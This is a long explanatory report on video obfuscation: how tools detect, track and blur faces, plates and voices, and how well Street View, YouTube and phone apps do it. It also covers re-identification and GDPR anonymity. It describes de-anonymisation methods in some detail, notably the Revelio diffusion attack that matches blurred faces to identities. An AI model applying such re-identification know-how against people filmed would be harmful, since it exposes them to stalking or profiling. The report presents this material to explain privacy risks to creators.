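# Automatic hiding of faces, signs and voices in video: capabilities, limits and user demand

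## What it takes to hide a person in a video

Automatic obfuscation is the use of software to alter part of a recording so that it no longer reveals a person's identity or a fact about them. People who post videos use it to cover the faces of friends and passers-by, to mask signs, number plates and screens, and to disguise voices. *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 methods by Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), dates the first technique built for the purpose to 1996, five years after the first successful demonstration of automatic face recognition. Its standard is that neither a machine nor a human observer should recognise the person, and that the picture should still serve its purpose.

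A tool meets that standard only if it finds the sensitive item, the altered version no longer carries information about that item, and the rest of the video doesn't reveal who the person is. A good score on one of these requirements is no evidence about the others.

For example, a creator might film a 20-second street vlog of a friend walking past some shops. The friend's face is in view throughout, a shop sign passes behind her, and she talks about her day. She is happy to appear, but would rather strangers, her employer and a former partner not find her through the clip. At 30 frames a second, the creator has to edit 600 frames and the soundtrack to hide her identity.

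### From the raw clip to the uploaded file

Software begins by detecting the sensitive items in a frame. A face detector returns a box around each face, and a text detector does the same for the sign. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026) is a software package for hiding faces and comparing the methods. Its video pipeline detects the faces in each frame, alters those regions with the chosen method, and puts them back into the picture. To work in real time, the package can skip detection on some frames and reuse the last boxes, which makes it slightly less accurate. In the vlog, the errors would occur when the friend turns quickly and the old box no longer fits her face.

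The usual measure of detection is recall, the share of sensitive items that the software finds. At 98% recall, the software would miss the friend's face in 12 of 600 frames, and a viewer needs to pause on only one of them to see her. Software can also find a face without covering enough of it, so *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data* (2026), which blurs faces and number plates in street footage, scores detection and protection separately. An object counts as detected if the area shared by a blur patch and the object's box is at least 30% of the total area the two cover together. It counts as protected only if the blur covers at least 80% of the box. A patch that sat wholly inside the friend's face and covered a third of it would count as a detection but leave most of her face visible.

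Tracking then links the detections across frames. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) lets bystanders, people who appear in a recording they neither made nor agreed to, signal to a nearby camera that they want privacy. It gives each face a number that stays the same across frames, and blurs the flagged faces in every frame. The same numbering would let the vlogger blur one friend and not another. Tracking also fills the gaps between detections. For *UDVideoQA* (2026), a collection of traffic videos, software first blurs everything that moves, and human annotators then draw a region around anything that needs correction. The software predicts where that target will go, updates its position with new detections, and redraws the outline when the target's shape or path changes markedly. The blur can then stay on the target when something briefly blocks the view.

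The next step is to alter the area to be hidden. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with the nearest ones weighted most heavily. Pixelation, also called mosaic, divides the area into blocks and fills each block with its average colour. Both leave a coarse version of the original. Solid masking covers the area with one colour, so none of its original pixels remain. Face replacement puts a computer-generated face in place of the real one.

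Replacements are hard to keep consistent in video. A method built for still pictures invents a face for each frame separately, and Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026) show in *ReGenHuman* that the invented identity drifts during the clip. Their system generates whole clips at once and replaces the entire body. It works from a stick-figure pose, an outline, a depth map and a written caption, so no original pixel of the person reaches the output. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) describes another whole-body method for video. Such replacement is slow. Sun and colleagues report that a five-second clip takes about two minutes on one professional graphics card, and at that rate the vlog would take about eight minutes.

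Editing the picture does not change the sound. Voice anonymisation changes speech so that the speaker cannot be recognised but the words stay intelligible. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, the report on a public competition between such systems, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the result as the voice of a "pseudo-speaker", who may not correspond to any real person. They also point out that the words and the background noise can reveal who is speaking. If the friend mentions where she works, listeners will still hear it after her voice has been changed.

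Last, the program exports the altered frames and sound as a new file. The export has to make the blur part of the picture, because anyone who receives an editing project with the blur on a separate layer can switch that layer off. The new file should also leave out the place and time that the phone may have recorded in the original. Editing the video does not change the caption or the account name, which are stored outside the file.

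| Tool | What it changes in the vlog | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or pixelation of the face | Fine detail of the face | A coarse trace of the face; hair, clothes, build, walk; sign; voice |
| Solid mask on the face | The whole face | Hair, clothes, build, walk; sign; voice |
| Face replacement | The face, which becomes someone else's | Clothes, build, walk; sign; voice |
| Whole-body replacement | Face, hair, skin and clothes | Walk; voice; the sign, unless the background goes too |
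| Mask on the sign | The shop's name | The shopfront and street; the friend; voice |
| Voice anonymisation | The sound of the voice | The words; street noise; the whole picture |
| Removal of file data | Recorded place and time | Everything in the picture and on the sound track; the caption |

### What an adversary wants

Re-identification means linking an obfuscated recording back to a known person, which can be done without a clear view of the face and sometimes without a name. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, treats people as identifiable if someone can single them out from others or link separate records about them, even without knowing their names. A former partner who recognises the friend's coat has re-identified her, and so has a program that matches the vlog to her holiday photographs.

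Restoration means producing a clear image from an obfuscated one. The result may be wrong, since software can generate a convincing face that belongs to nobody in the clip. An adversary can at least check a restored name from the shop sign against a map.

Attribute inference means working out facts such as age, income or home town from a recording, with or without knowing who is in it. It doesn't require a visible face. In *The language of gait*, participants watched clips of people walking with blurred faces and judged the walkers' emotional state. The share who judged correctly was 98% and 88% for two clips of neutral walking, and 66% and 91% for two clips of happy walking. Inference is easier from the vlog, where the sign narrows down the town and the friend's accent and clothes invite guesses about her background and income.

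A solid black box over a person's face prevents anyone from restoring the face, but the person's coat, accent or a nearby sign may still identify them. Saying that a tool "protects privacy" therefore means little without specifying what it prevents, such as restoring a face or identifying a person.

### Who the adversary is

A modest blur will usually hide the friend from a casual viewer, who has never met her and has nothing to compare her with. People are bad at identifying strangers' faces even when they have a comparison. *Masked and elusive* cites earlier experiments in which accuracy for unfamiliar faces was as low as 29% with security-camera images, compared with 64% with better stills.

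Acquaintances are far harder to fool, and they are probably the people most video posters need to hide from. In *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017), 31 undergraduates tried to recognise ten celebrities and ten fellow students from pixelated faces and from voices with altered pitch, at four strengths of each. The strongest pitch change prevented them from recognising voices, but they still recognised some faces at the strongest pixelation. *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (2007) offers part of an explanation. As the mask on the face grew stronger, visible cues around it, such as hair and clothes, partly made up for the loss, and no mask was fully effective. Both experiments tested human recognition, so they don't show whether pitch change also prevents machines from recognising a voice.

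An informed attacker knows which obfuscation method the creator used and can train on its output. In the VoicePrivacy competition, this attacker has several recordings of each candidate speaker and a copy of the anonymisation system. The attacker runs the recordings through that system, trains a speaker-matching program on speech altered in the same way, and compares the altered recordings with the anonymised speech. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) argues that even this test was too weak, because the matching program the organisers supplied ignored similarities in what people said and did not use the strongest available design. Withstanding a weak attacker is little evidence that a system protects speakers. For pictures, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* that a handful of reference images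 is enough to threaten a person's privacy, even with obfuscation.

A platform has no particular interest in the friend, but it can run a vision-language model, which answers questions about images or video in text, on everything its users upload. Blurring faces hardly hinders such a model. When Sun and colleagues asked one multiple-choice questions about short clips, it answered 86.4% correctly on the untouched clips and 86.9% with the faces blurred. The questions came from descriptions of the clips, so the result shows that the model could still understand the scene, but not how well it could profile the people. If the blurring tool runs on the platform's own servers, the platform has also received the original video. Other people can use such models too. The ICO lists AI chatbots among the ordinary resources of a "motivated intruder", alongside the electoral roll and press archives.

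### Why video is harder than a photo

The detector can miss in any of the vlog's 600 frames, and combining frames can reveal text that is unreadable in each one. When pixelated text moves, the blocks fall differently across the letters in each frame. The editing software maker Movavi describes how a developer used free tools to combine dozens of such frames until the hidden words became legible.

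Movement also helps viewers identify people. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring*, Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001) showed viewers degraded television clips of famous people. The viewers still recognised some of the faces, and did better with moving clips than with still images. *Face search in CCTV surveillance* reports mixed evidence for strangers' faces, but finds that movement helps most consistently with familiar people, particularly in poor footage, such as a blurred video of a friend. Even replacing the whole body can leave a person's gait visible, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge of their own method, which copies the original pose exactly.

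Context can also identify a person, and it accumulates within a clip and across an account. Sources that identify nobody separately may do so in combination, which the ICO calls the mosaic or jigsaw effect. In the ICO's example, Netflix published film ratings from 500,000 subscribers as anonymous in 2006, and researchers picked out the records of known users by comparing the ratings with a public film database. A vlogger who posts weekly supplies similar pieces, with the shop in one clip, the coat in another and the walk to work in a third. She cannot count on taking any of it back, because she does not control copies of a public video.

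Wei and colleagues find that most face-replacement methods are designed for still images and that consistency over time gets too little attention. They still argue that hiding the face alone is worthwhile, because commercial recognition systems, watchlists and web-scale search most often target the face.

### Protection and a video still worth watching

The creator could black out the friend, mute the sound and mask the street, but the video would not be worth watching. Every practical tool gives up some protection to keep the video watchable, and researchers met this problem early. In the studies that Wei and colleagues review, moderate blur in office video hid who was there while still showing posture and activity. It failed in video of people working from home, because a blur weak enough to show what someone was doing also let viewers recognise the person from movement and surroundings.

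Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off. They altered 500 video sequences of people and had an existing matching program search for each person in unaltered footage. On a separate set of clips, they tested how well a vision-language model could still answer questions, and used another model to rate how real the video looked.

| Treatment | Correct first match, same clothes | Correct first match, changed clothes | Questions answered correctly | Realism score |
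|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face blur only | 100% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Blur over the whole body | 50.0% | 40.0% | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| Pixelation over the whole body | 100% | 84.8% | 78.2% | 60.9% |
| Blackout of the whole body | 7.6% | 17.4% | 73.5% | 69.8% |
| Whole-body replacement | 3.2% | 1.4% | 82.4% | 89.5% |

Face blur kept the video useful but left the body fully recognisable. Blackout hid the body but made the video less useful. Pixelation did badly on both counts, so making a video uglier does not necessarily protect the person in it. Whole-body replacement appears to avoid this trade-off, but its low match rates come from a ready-made matching program, and an informed attacker who trained one on replaced bodies might do better.

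How useful an edited video is also depends on who it is for. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) measures usefulness by how well software still detects people and objects, and finds that overall performance drops under every method it compares. A version of Sun and colleagues' system also replaces the background, which removes nearly all legible text and lowers the question-answering model's score by only about half a point more. That small drop is well worth accepting for a research data set, but a street vlog would lose the real street, which is what its audience wants to see.

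There is also no single setting that suits everybody. In *Imago Obscura*, Monteiro, Wu and Das (2025) asked seven experienced image editors to hide whatever was sensitive in photographs. Editors who picked the same photograph often hid different things in it, depending on whom they imagined sharing it with and what they feared. The vlogger's friend might want her face covered and not mind the sign, but if she works in the shop, she may care more about hiding the sign.

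## Google Street View and YouTube: automatic blurring at scale

Google could not ask the passers-by in its street photographs what they wanted hidden, so it blurred everyone's faces and number plates. The Register's *Google trials Street View face-blurring tech* (2008) reported the first trial, on images of Manhattan, in May 2008. Google said the work had taken a year and required advances in automatic face detection. At first the company blurred images only in some countries, to comply with local privacy law, and it extended the blurring worldwide after further pressure from legislators and regulators. Google says it now applies the blurring to all Street View images.

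### How Street View found faces and plates

*Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) describes a system with two stages. The first is a sliding-window detector, a program that tests rectangles of many sizes at every position in an image and scores how closely each one resembles a face or a plate. Everything that scores above a threshold becomes a candidate for blurring. A low threshold catches more real faces, but also more hubcaps and shop-window dummies. Google set the detector to catch as much as possible and accepted many false alarms, which is sensible when a missed face is more likely to harm somebody than a blurred hubcap.

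The second stage removes many of the false alarms by using knowledge about street scenes that the detector lacks, since the detector checks each rectangle separately. For example, a filter of this kind could reject a "face" as wide as a car. In ITPro's *New privacy safeguards for Google Street View*, Google's privacy counsel Peter Fleischer says that the remaining false alarms lowered the quality of the maps, and that Google needed to keep unblurred originals for a time to improve the software.

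Without human checking, the system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of faces and 94–96% of plates in Street View test sets. Frome and colleagues argued that the best detectors of 2009 could not reach the necessary recall without further help, although some researchers considered face detection "solved".

### What detectors find now

Detectors have improved a great deal since then, though unevenly. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) ran several blurring tools on street footage in which they had marked 349 faces and 610 plates by hand. A face or plate again counts as protected if the blur covers at least 80% of its marked box.

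| Tool | Faces protected | Plates protected | Face blurs where there was no face |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 93.4% | 149 |
| deface | 96.6% | Does not cover plates | 414 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 486 |
| EgoBlur, lowered threshold | 59.9% | 63.8% | 148 |
| EgoBlur, default threshold | 42.7% | 40.7% | 3 |

FM-Anonymize is the team's own system, and they chose its settings on these same recordings. It did about as well on PP4AV, a public set of driving images that they had kept aside for testing, where it protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of plates. But it takes about three seconds to process each frame on a fast graphics card, so a ten-second clip would take a quarter of an hour.

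EgoBlur is a blurring tool for footage from head-worn cameras, and how many faces it misses depends heavily on its detection threshold. At the default threshold, it produced almost no false alarms but missed more than half the faces. Anyone who kept that default would get much worse protection than Google reported for Street View in 2009, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different images.

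A blurring tool can detect many more faces than it protects. On the PP4AV dataset, where the marked boxes enclose the whole head, deface located 84.8% of the faces but protected only 15.9%, even after the team enlarged the tool's blur patches to allow for the bigger boxes.

Small faces are the hardest problem. By default, FM-Anonymize does not blur faces under 8 by 8 pixels, on the grounds that people cannot recognise a stranger at that size. Buettner and colleagues warn that acquaintances or machines might still do so. When they removed the size limit in tests on PP4AV, missed faces fell from 80 to 43, but false blurs rose from 6,439 to 34,638. Faces behind car windows are also hard to detect. In the team's own footage, the system missed 10 faces when it ran a second search on enlarged vehicle images and 23 when it did not. Turned heads had a smaller effect, with 18 faces missed when the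 system blurred only heads turned no further than a full profile.

A published recall figure also depends on which faces are counted. Mapillary, a company that collects street-level photographs, claimed more than 99% recall in *Protecting Privacy in the World of Better Maps* (2019), but for "identifiable" faces and plates. *Smart City Intersections* (2022), which describes a blurring system for street cameras, excludes objects below a certain pixel area from its calculation. Such a cut-off can have a large effect. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system failed on 22% of images at its default minimum face size and on 3.3% after the researchers lowered the minimum. Most of the failures at the default setting were small faces from security cameras.

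A face detector can do well on ordinary footage but much worse on difficult footage. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), a collection of video from head-worn cameras, used a detector called RetinaFace to blur bystanders. The detector found over 99% of faces in a sample of 150 typical frames, but just over 87% in an audit of the most challenging sessions. The lower figure is probably the better guide for someone filming a friend at night in a crowd.

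Face detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds labels for sex and ethnicity to a standard set of face images, reviews earlier studies and finds that detectors tend to do worse on darker-skinned people, but that the studies contradict one another on sex. *The Visual Experience Dataset* reports that most detectors it tested did worse on non-white and non-adult faces, and it uses RetinaFace partly because that detector performed well across age and race.

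Differences between products may explain some of the disagreement about sex. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on images degraded with noise and blur. Men had lower odds of an error than women with Microsoft's and Google's detectors, but slightly higher odds with Amazon's. Across all three, the odds rose by about 0.4% for each year of a person's age, or roughly 17% over 40 years. These are old versions of the products, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gaps are today. But they show that error rates can differ between groups, so an average of 99% may not apply equally to everyone.

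### YouTube's face blur

Google takes Street View's still pictures itself, but YouTube carries other people's videos, and the company left the decision to blur faces in them to the uploader. YouTube launched face blurring in July 2012, mainly with protest footage in mind. Greenemeier's *YouTube Promotes Anonymity with Face-Blurring Tool* reported at the time that police had prosecuted people after analysing their faces and other clues in online videos. Dark Reading's *YouTube Adds Face Blurring For Privacy* says that human rights groups had asked for such a tool, and that YouTube also wanted to respond to complaints from people filmed against their will.

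Conway's announcement, *Face blurring*, cites a report by the human rights organisation WITNESS, which found that no video-sharing site or hardware maker offered users a way to blur faces. It also gives the everyday example of a parent who wants to share the winning point of a child's basketball game without showing the other children's faces. This case was harder than it sounds because many detectors find children less reliably.

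The first version had a single button, "Blur All Faces". YouTube processed the video, showed a preview, saved a blurred copy and offered to delete the original. Conway warned that the tool could miss faces or frames because of the angle, the lighting, obstructions or poor video quality, and advised dissatisfied users to keep the video private.

Later versions gave uploaders more control. YouTube's *Blur moving objects in your video with the new Custom blurring tool* (2016) introduced a box that users can draw around anything, such as a number plate or a bank statement. The box then follows the object as it moves. Social Media Today reported that a 2020 update let users adjust the position, size and duration of both kinds of blur.

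YouTube's current help page, *Blur your videos*, describes a tool that suits vloggers better than protesters. The creator opens the video in YouTube Studio on a computer, waits for the software to find faces, and picks the ones to blur. This makes it easy to hide one friend and leave another visible. To hide a crowd, the creator has to select the faces, which the 2012 design would have blurred all at once, and draw a box by hand over anyone the software missed. Since June 2025, creators have been unable to restore the original after saving, so it's wise to keep a private copy.

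### Missed frames

A face detector with excellent recall on photographs can still leave a face exposed in nearly every video. A ten-second video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so a detector that finds a face in 99% of frames misses it in about three. If the misses are independent, the chance that the face is exposed in at least one frame is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Recall per frame | Average number of exposed frames in 300 | Chance of at least one, if misses are independent |
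|---|---|---|
| 89% | 33 | Practically 100% |
| 97.1% | 8.7 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 3% |

The first two rows use the face figures for Street View and FM-Anonymize. Both figures come from separate images rather than one face followed through a clip, so they show only the scale of the problem. Even a per-frame detection rate of 99.9% would leave the face exposed in at least one frame in about a quarter of ten-second clips.

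Tracking can fill in frames the detector misses. If the software finds the friend's face in frames 100 and 102, it can blur the position between them in frame 101. With a finished recording, it can also work backwards to cover the moments before the detector first found her. If tracking repaired every isolated miss, the face would stay visible only where the detector failed in two or more consecutive frames. At 99% recall with independent misses, the face would then be visible in about 3% of ten-second clips instead of 95%.

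Real misses are not independent, though. A face that is too small, too dark or half hidden in one frame will usually still be so in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. *Smart City Intersections* reports that tree branches, other people's bodies and covered plate edges led to "consistent false negatives".

Clustering makes exposure less frequent but longer. If misses come in runs of 30 frames and average recall stays at 99%, an average of three missed frames per clip means one run in every ten clips. Nine clips are clean, and in the tenth the face is visible for a second. Tracking helps less with such a run, because in a second the friend can turn or change direction, and a box that slides from her last known position to the next may miss her. If the detector never finds her, there is no track to extend. Average recall could be 99% because everyone is briefly exposed, or because one person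 in a hundred is exposed throughout.

A creator who previews the video at normal speed will probably notice a face that stays uncovered for a second, and can blur it by hand. A face exposed for a single frame is easy to miss, but anyone can download the clip and step through it frame by frame. Creators should therefore check frame by frame before they publish, at least around the points where a face enters the picture, turns, or passes behind something.

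### What the apps offer in 2026

Outside YouTube, the tools are patchy, and several of them work only on photographs.

| Product | Works on | What it can hide | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Street View | Google's own street images | Faces and number plates | Automatic |
| YouTube Studio | Video | Detected faces, or any area the creator marks | The creator selects it |
| Instagram's Edits app | Video | A chosen person or object | The creator applies an effect |
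| TikTok | Video | No face blur in its 2022 list of editing tools | – |
| Signal | Photos | Detected faces, or anything the user brushes over | The user taps the blur tool |
| Apple Photos | Photos | A face the user brushes over | The user opens Clean Up |
| Android's Photos app | Photos | Anything the user draws over | The user picks the pen |

Instagram's option is the newest of these. In December 2025, Meta added effects, including blur, that users can apply to particular people or objects in a video (*Introducing Edits*, 2025). The effects run on SAM 3, the same model that locates people and vehicles for FM-Anonymize. SocialBee, which sells social media software, describes the blur and pixel effects as a way to hide faces. But Meta presents them as decoration, alongside glitter and scribbles, and makes no claim about how reliably they cover anyone.

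The editing tools listed by TikTok (2022) cover trimming, sound, text, speed, framing and overlays, but not face blurring. A creator could place a picture over someone's face, but none of the listed tools would find the face automatically. The list is old and may not include every effect in the app today.

Signal developed its blur tool in response to the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in 2020. The tool does all its processing on the user's phone, so the company never receives the unblurred photo (moxie0, 2020, *Blur tools for Signal*), whereas YouTube blurs videos after they are uploaded. Signal uses the face detection built into Android and iOS, and it added a manual blur brush because that detection misses faces and may be biased.

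Apple's Clean Up tool is designed to remove unwanted objects from photos, but Apple notes that it may also pixelate a face if the user brushes over it. This works on iPhones from iOS 18 onwards, according to Tom's Guide's *Your iPhone has a hidden face-blurring feature*. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends that users of Android's Photos app use the marker pen to cover the area they want to hide, and cautions that attackers can reverse some forms of blur.

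None of the tools for people's own photos and videos hides faces by default. The person posting has to think of the risk, know that the tool exists and, on YouTube, switch to a computer. Bystanders have no say. Google could make blurring automatic in Street View because it owned the pictures and map users don't need to see pedestrians' faces. On a video platform, most faces belong to people who want to be seen, so blurring everyone by default would usually be wrong. Prompting uploaders about faces in the background would avoid that problem.

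### When blurred footage is legally anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, a recording is anonymous only if neither its holder nor anyone else can identify the people in it by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Singling a person out counts as identifying them, as it does in the ICO's guidance.

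Footage with only the faces blurred will often fail this test, because body, voice and surroundings can still identify people. *Generative Video Anonymization* reports that a body-matching program did exactly as well on footage with only the face anonymised as on untouched footage. It picked the right person first 29.4% of the time on one set of videos and 97.5% on another.

As long as a company keeps the unblurred original, it can also link the blurred version back to the people in it. ITPro reports that European regulators raised this with Google, and that after consulting them the company promised not to keep unblurred Street View panoramas longer than necessary. Once every original is gone, a silent clip of distant figures might count as anonymous, but the vlogger's clip of her friend almost certainly would not, because it hides the face and leaves the coat, the voice and the shop sign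 intact.

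## Blurred faces restored: the Revelio attack and a false unmasking

A program may still be able to recognise a face that has been blurred in every frame, because blurring leaves some of the original picture's information intact. In *Revelio*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues matched 95.9% of heavily blurred portraits to the right person out of about 6,000 candidates. Their attack needs other photographs of the person, and they tested it only on still pictures, mostly of people facing the camera.

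### What a Gaussian blur leaves behind

For each pixel, a Gaussian blur averages the square of pixels around it, and gives a pixel i columns and j rows from the centre the weight

G(i, j) = (1 / 2πσ²) × e^(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²)

The spread, σ (sigma), determines how quickly the weights fall with distance, so a larger σ gives a stronger blur. The kernel size, K, is the width of the square in pixels, and it has to be odd so that the square has a central pixel. Enlarging the square without raising σ would change little, because the outer pixels would have almost no weight. PyTorch and OpenCV, two widely used software libraries, therefore calculate σ from K:

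σ = 0.3 × ((K − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8

This rule gives a σ of 0.3 × 39 + 0.8 = 12.5 pixels for K = 81 and 5.9 pixels for K = 37. Zhai and colleagues call these settings heavy and light blur. The default in *FDeID-Toolbox*, K = 51, falls between them, with a σ of 8 pixels under the same rule.

How much a given blur setting hides depends on the size of the picture. The portraits in the Revelio tests were 256 by 256 pixels, so a spread of 12.5 pixels was about 5% of the width. On a portrait 512 pixels wide, K = 81 would hide only about as much as K = 37 does at 256. A creator who keeps the same setting therefore gets less protection in a close-up or after switching to a higher-resolution camera.

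Stripes are a simple way to see what a blur does to detail. Suppose a 256-pixel picture contains evenly spaced light and dark stripes that shade gradually into each other. The formula gives the share of the stripes' contrast that remains after blurring.

| Pairs of stripes across the picture | Contrast left at K = 37 | Contrast left at K = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 83% |
| 4 | 85% | 47% |
| 8 | 51% | 5% |
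| 16 | 7% | Practically none |

In a portrait, the broad patterns show the shape of the head, the hairline, the skin tone and the rough position of the eyes and mouth. The narrow ones show eyelashes, wrinkles and the edges of the lips. Heavy blur destroys the narrow patterns but only weakens the broad ones, so blurred images of two people with different features usually still differ.

Nobody can recover the finest details of a heavily blurred face exactly. Software could in principle restore each pattern by dividing it by the share left after blurring, but only if the file stored the blurred values with unlimited precision. Ordinary image files store only 256 levels of brightness per colour, so rounding erases the faintest patterns, and dividing by a share close to zero magnifies the rounding errors.

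*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argued on similar grounds that deblurring tools could not restore faces from strong Gaussian blur, and added that Google had blurred Street View since 2009 without any major deblurring incident. The argument holds for the detail that blurring removes. But an attacker who wants a name only has to tell the friend in the vlog apart from other candidates, and the broad patterns that remain may be enough for that. If the attacker has other photographs of her, those can supply the missing detail.

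### Earlier attacks

An attacker can use the information left in a blurred face to identify the person without restoring the face. The attacker blurs a collection of labelled photographs, trains a recognition program on the blurred versions, and runs it on the blurred face. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov showed in 2016 that this approach could work. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers train software to recognize pixelated faces*, they trained neural networks on four well-known image sets until the networks were at least 90% accurate. They then obscured the images with three privacy tools and trained the networks further on the obscured images.

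Zhai and colleagues cite a more recent study in which this kind of program was right about 65% of the time, with heavy blur and many candidates. The program produces a name but no picture, so it doesn't work on someone who is not on the attacker's list.

A team led by Cavedon restored pixelated video in 2011 by combining several frames, but the method does not work on Gaussian blur. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) criticised developers of face anonymisation for sometimes making impressive claims without convincing tests. They examined 15 techniques and trained a neural network to reconstruct the approximate original faces from the altered ones. The Gaussian blur they used was fairly weak (K = 29).

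General restoration tools, such as GFP-GAN and DifFace, repair pictures spoiled by camera shake or poor light. Their developers aimed for a believable face rather than an accurate one.

### How Revelio works

Revelio uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Without guidance, the model would produce an arbitrary face, so Revelio feeds it the blurred photograph at every step. This steers it towards faces that, when blurred, would look like that photograph.

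Zhai and colleagues blurred 28,000 clear portraits and trained the model to reconstruct each original from its blurred version. Diffusion models also partly memorise their training images. Developers usually regard this as a defect, but here it helps the attacker. If the training set includes other photographs of the friend, the model may reproduce her actual features when it fills in what the blur destroyed.

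Because the process begins with random noise, each run produces a somewhat different face, and some faces resemble the person much more than others. Revelio therefore restores the same photograph 50 times. A face recognition program matches each result to the closest person in the reference portraits, and Revelio's answer is the person matched most often. Revelio then trains the model a little more on that person's other photographs and produces a sharper picture.

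The extra training slightly improves the likeness when the match is right. If the match is wrong, it would presumably make the restored face look more like the wrong person, giving the attacker a sharp portrait that seems to confirm the mistake.

Keeping the blur setting K secret offers little protection. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate K from the blurred picture, and its average error was less than 1. The restored faces were still good when the estimate was wrong by as much as 6. The attack also worked on pictures blurred with a different rule for σ, as long as the overall blur strength was similar.

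### Results on known people

Zhai and colleagues took their portraits from CelebA-HQ, a public set of 30,000 high-quality pictures of 6,217 celebrities. They used 28,000 of the portraits, showing 6,084 people, both for training and as the reference collection. For the main test, they blurred 97 other photographs of 50 of these people. Revelio correctly identified the person in all 97 under light blur and in 93 under heavy blur.

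| What the attacker does with the blurred face | Right person, light blur | Right person, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ordinary face recognition on it | 38.1% | 0% |
| Runs recognition trained on blurred faces | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| Restores it with PULSE | 0% | 0% |
| Restores it with GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| Restores it with DifFace | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Restores it with Fantômas, retrained | 35.0% | 8.0% |
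| Restores it with Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

The top row explains why heavy blur seems safe. An ordinary face recognition program failed on every heavily blurred face, and someone who checked a blur this way would conclude that it worked. Yet a program trained on blurred faces still identified about half of them. (The text of the paper assigns its two scores to the opposite blur levels from the results table, but even the lower one is far above chance.)

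General restoration tools can make identification harder. Under light blur, ordinary face recognition was right 38.1% of the time on the blurred faces, but only 26.8% after GFP-GAN had sharpened them. The tool had replaced blurred but real detail with clear features that were partly invented.

The comparison favours Revelio somewhat. The researchers retrained Fantômas and the recognition program for the blur in the test, but the other three tools were never meant for blur this heavy. The table is good evidence that an attacker who prepares for a particular blur can defeat it, but weaker evidence that Revelio's design is the best way to do so.

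### Where the attack is weaker

Revelio can name only people whose photographs the attacker already has, and it works best with many photographs of each person. The people in the main test had an average of 19 reference portraits each, and none had fewer than 12. With three to five, the restored faces looked as good but identification was less accurate, although Zhai and colleagues give no figure. A social media platform or a former partner could easily have 19 labelled pictures of the friend in the vlog, but a stranger who came across the clip would first have to guess who she was.

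Picture quality also matters. Accuracy fell to 70.6% when the researchers repeated the heavy-blur test on 150 pictures of 50 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of lower-resolution photographs with more varied poses. They still chose front-facing pictures, and did not investigate faces in profile, unusual expressions or partly hidden faces, all of which are common in a street vlog.

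Nor did they test video. A clip would give an attacker hundreds of views of the same face, which might help. On the other hand, phones and platforms compress video heavily, and compression turned out to affect the attack. Zhai and colleagues applied several countermeasures to lightly blurred pictures:

| Countermeasure | Right person |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Turning the blurred picture upside down | 87.6% |
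| Adding random noise | 0% |
| Saving the picture as a compressed JPEG | 0% |
| Using a box blur in place of a Gaussian blur | 0% |
| Saving as a JPEG, against an attacker who retrained for it | 88.7% |

A box blur gives every pixel in the square the same weight. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks* (2025), the box blur in this test was about as strong as the light Gaussian blur. Revelio therefore probably failed because the blur was unfamiliar, and an attacker might overcome that by training on it. The last row of the table shows that training the model on pictures that were both blurred and compressed restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers did not try the same with noise or box blur, so the zeros for those two show only that the attack fails without such training.

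Zhai and colleagues suggest that users could apply a different random mix of alterations to each picture. But they would rather users cover the whole face with a black or white square than try to stay ahead of attackers. They warn that a bar across the eyes is not enough.

They also argue that a stronger blur would make training more expensive but would not rule out the attack. They did not test this, and it can't be true at every strength. If a blur left only the average colour of the face, the attack could not distinguish one person from 6,000 others. Gaussian blur must therefore become safe at some strength for a given picture size, but these experiments do not show where. A face blurred that heavily would look much like a solid patch anyway.

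### People who are not in the database

The researchers also blurred 97 photographs of 91 people who were not in the model's training data. Some came from CelebA-HQ and the rest from a second portrait collection, FFHQ. Revelio could not name these people correctly, so the researchers tested whether it would detect that they were unknown and what sort of face it would produce.

Revelio treats a person as missing from the reference collection if none of the 50 restored faces comes close enough to anyone in it. With the best cut-off, it recognised 92% of missing people as missing and falsely matched the other 8% to someone in the collection. It also wrongly rejected 12% of the people who were in the collection. The researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off using the same pictures they used to report these rates, so an attacker would probably do worse.

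An error rate of 8% could produce many false names. If someone ran the system on 1,000 blurred passers-by, ten of whom were in the database, at these rates it would name eight or nine of the ten correctly and give wrong names to about 79 of the others.

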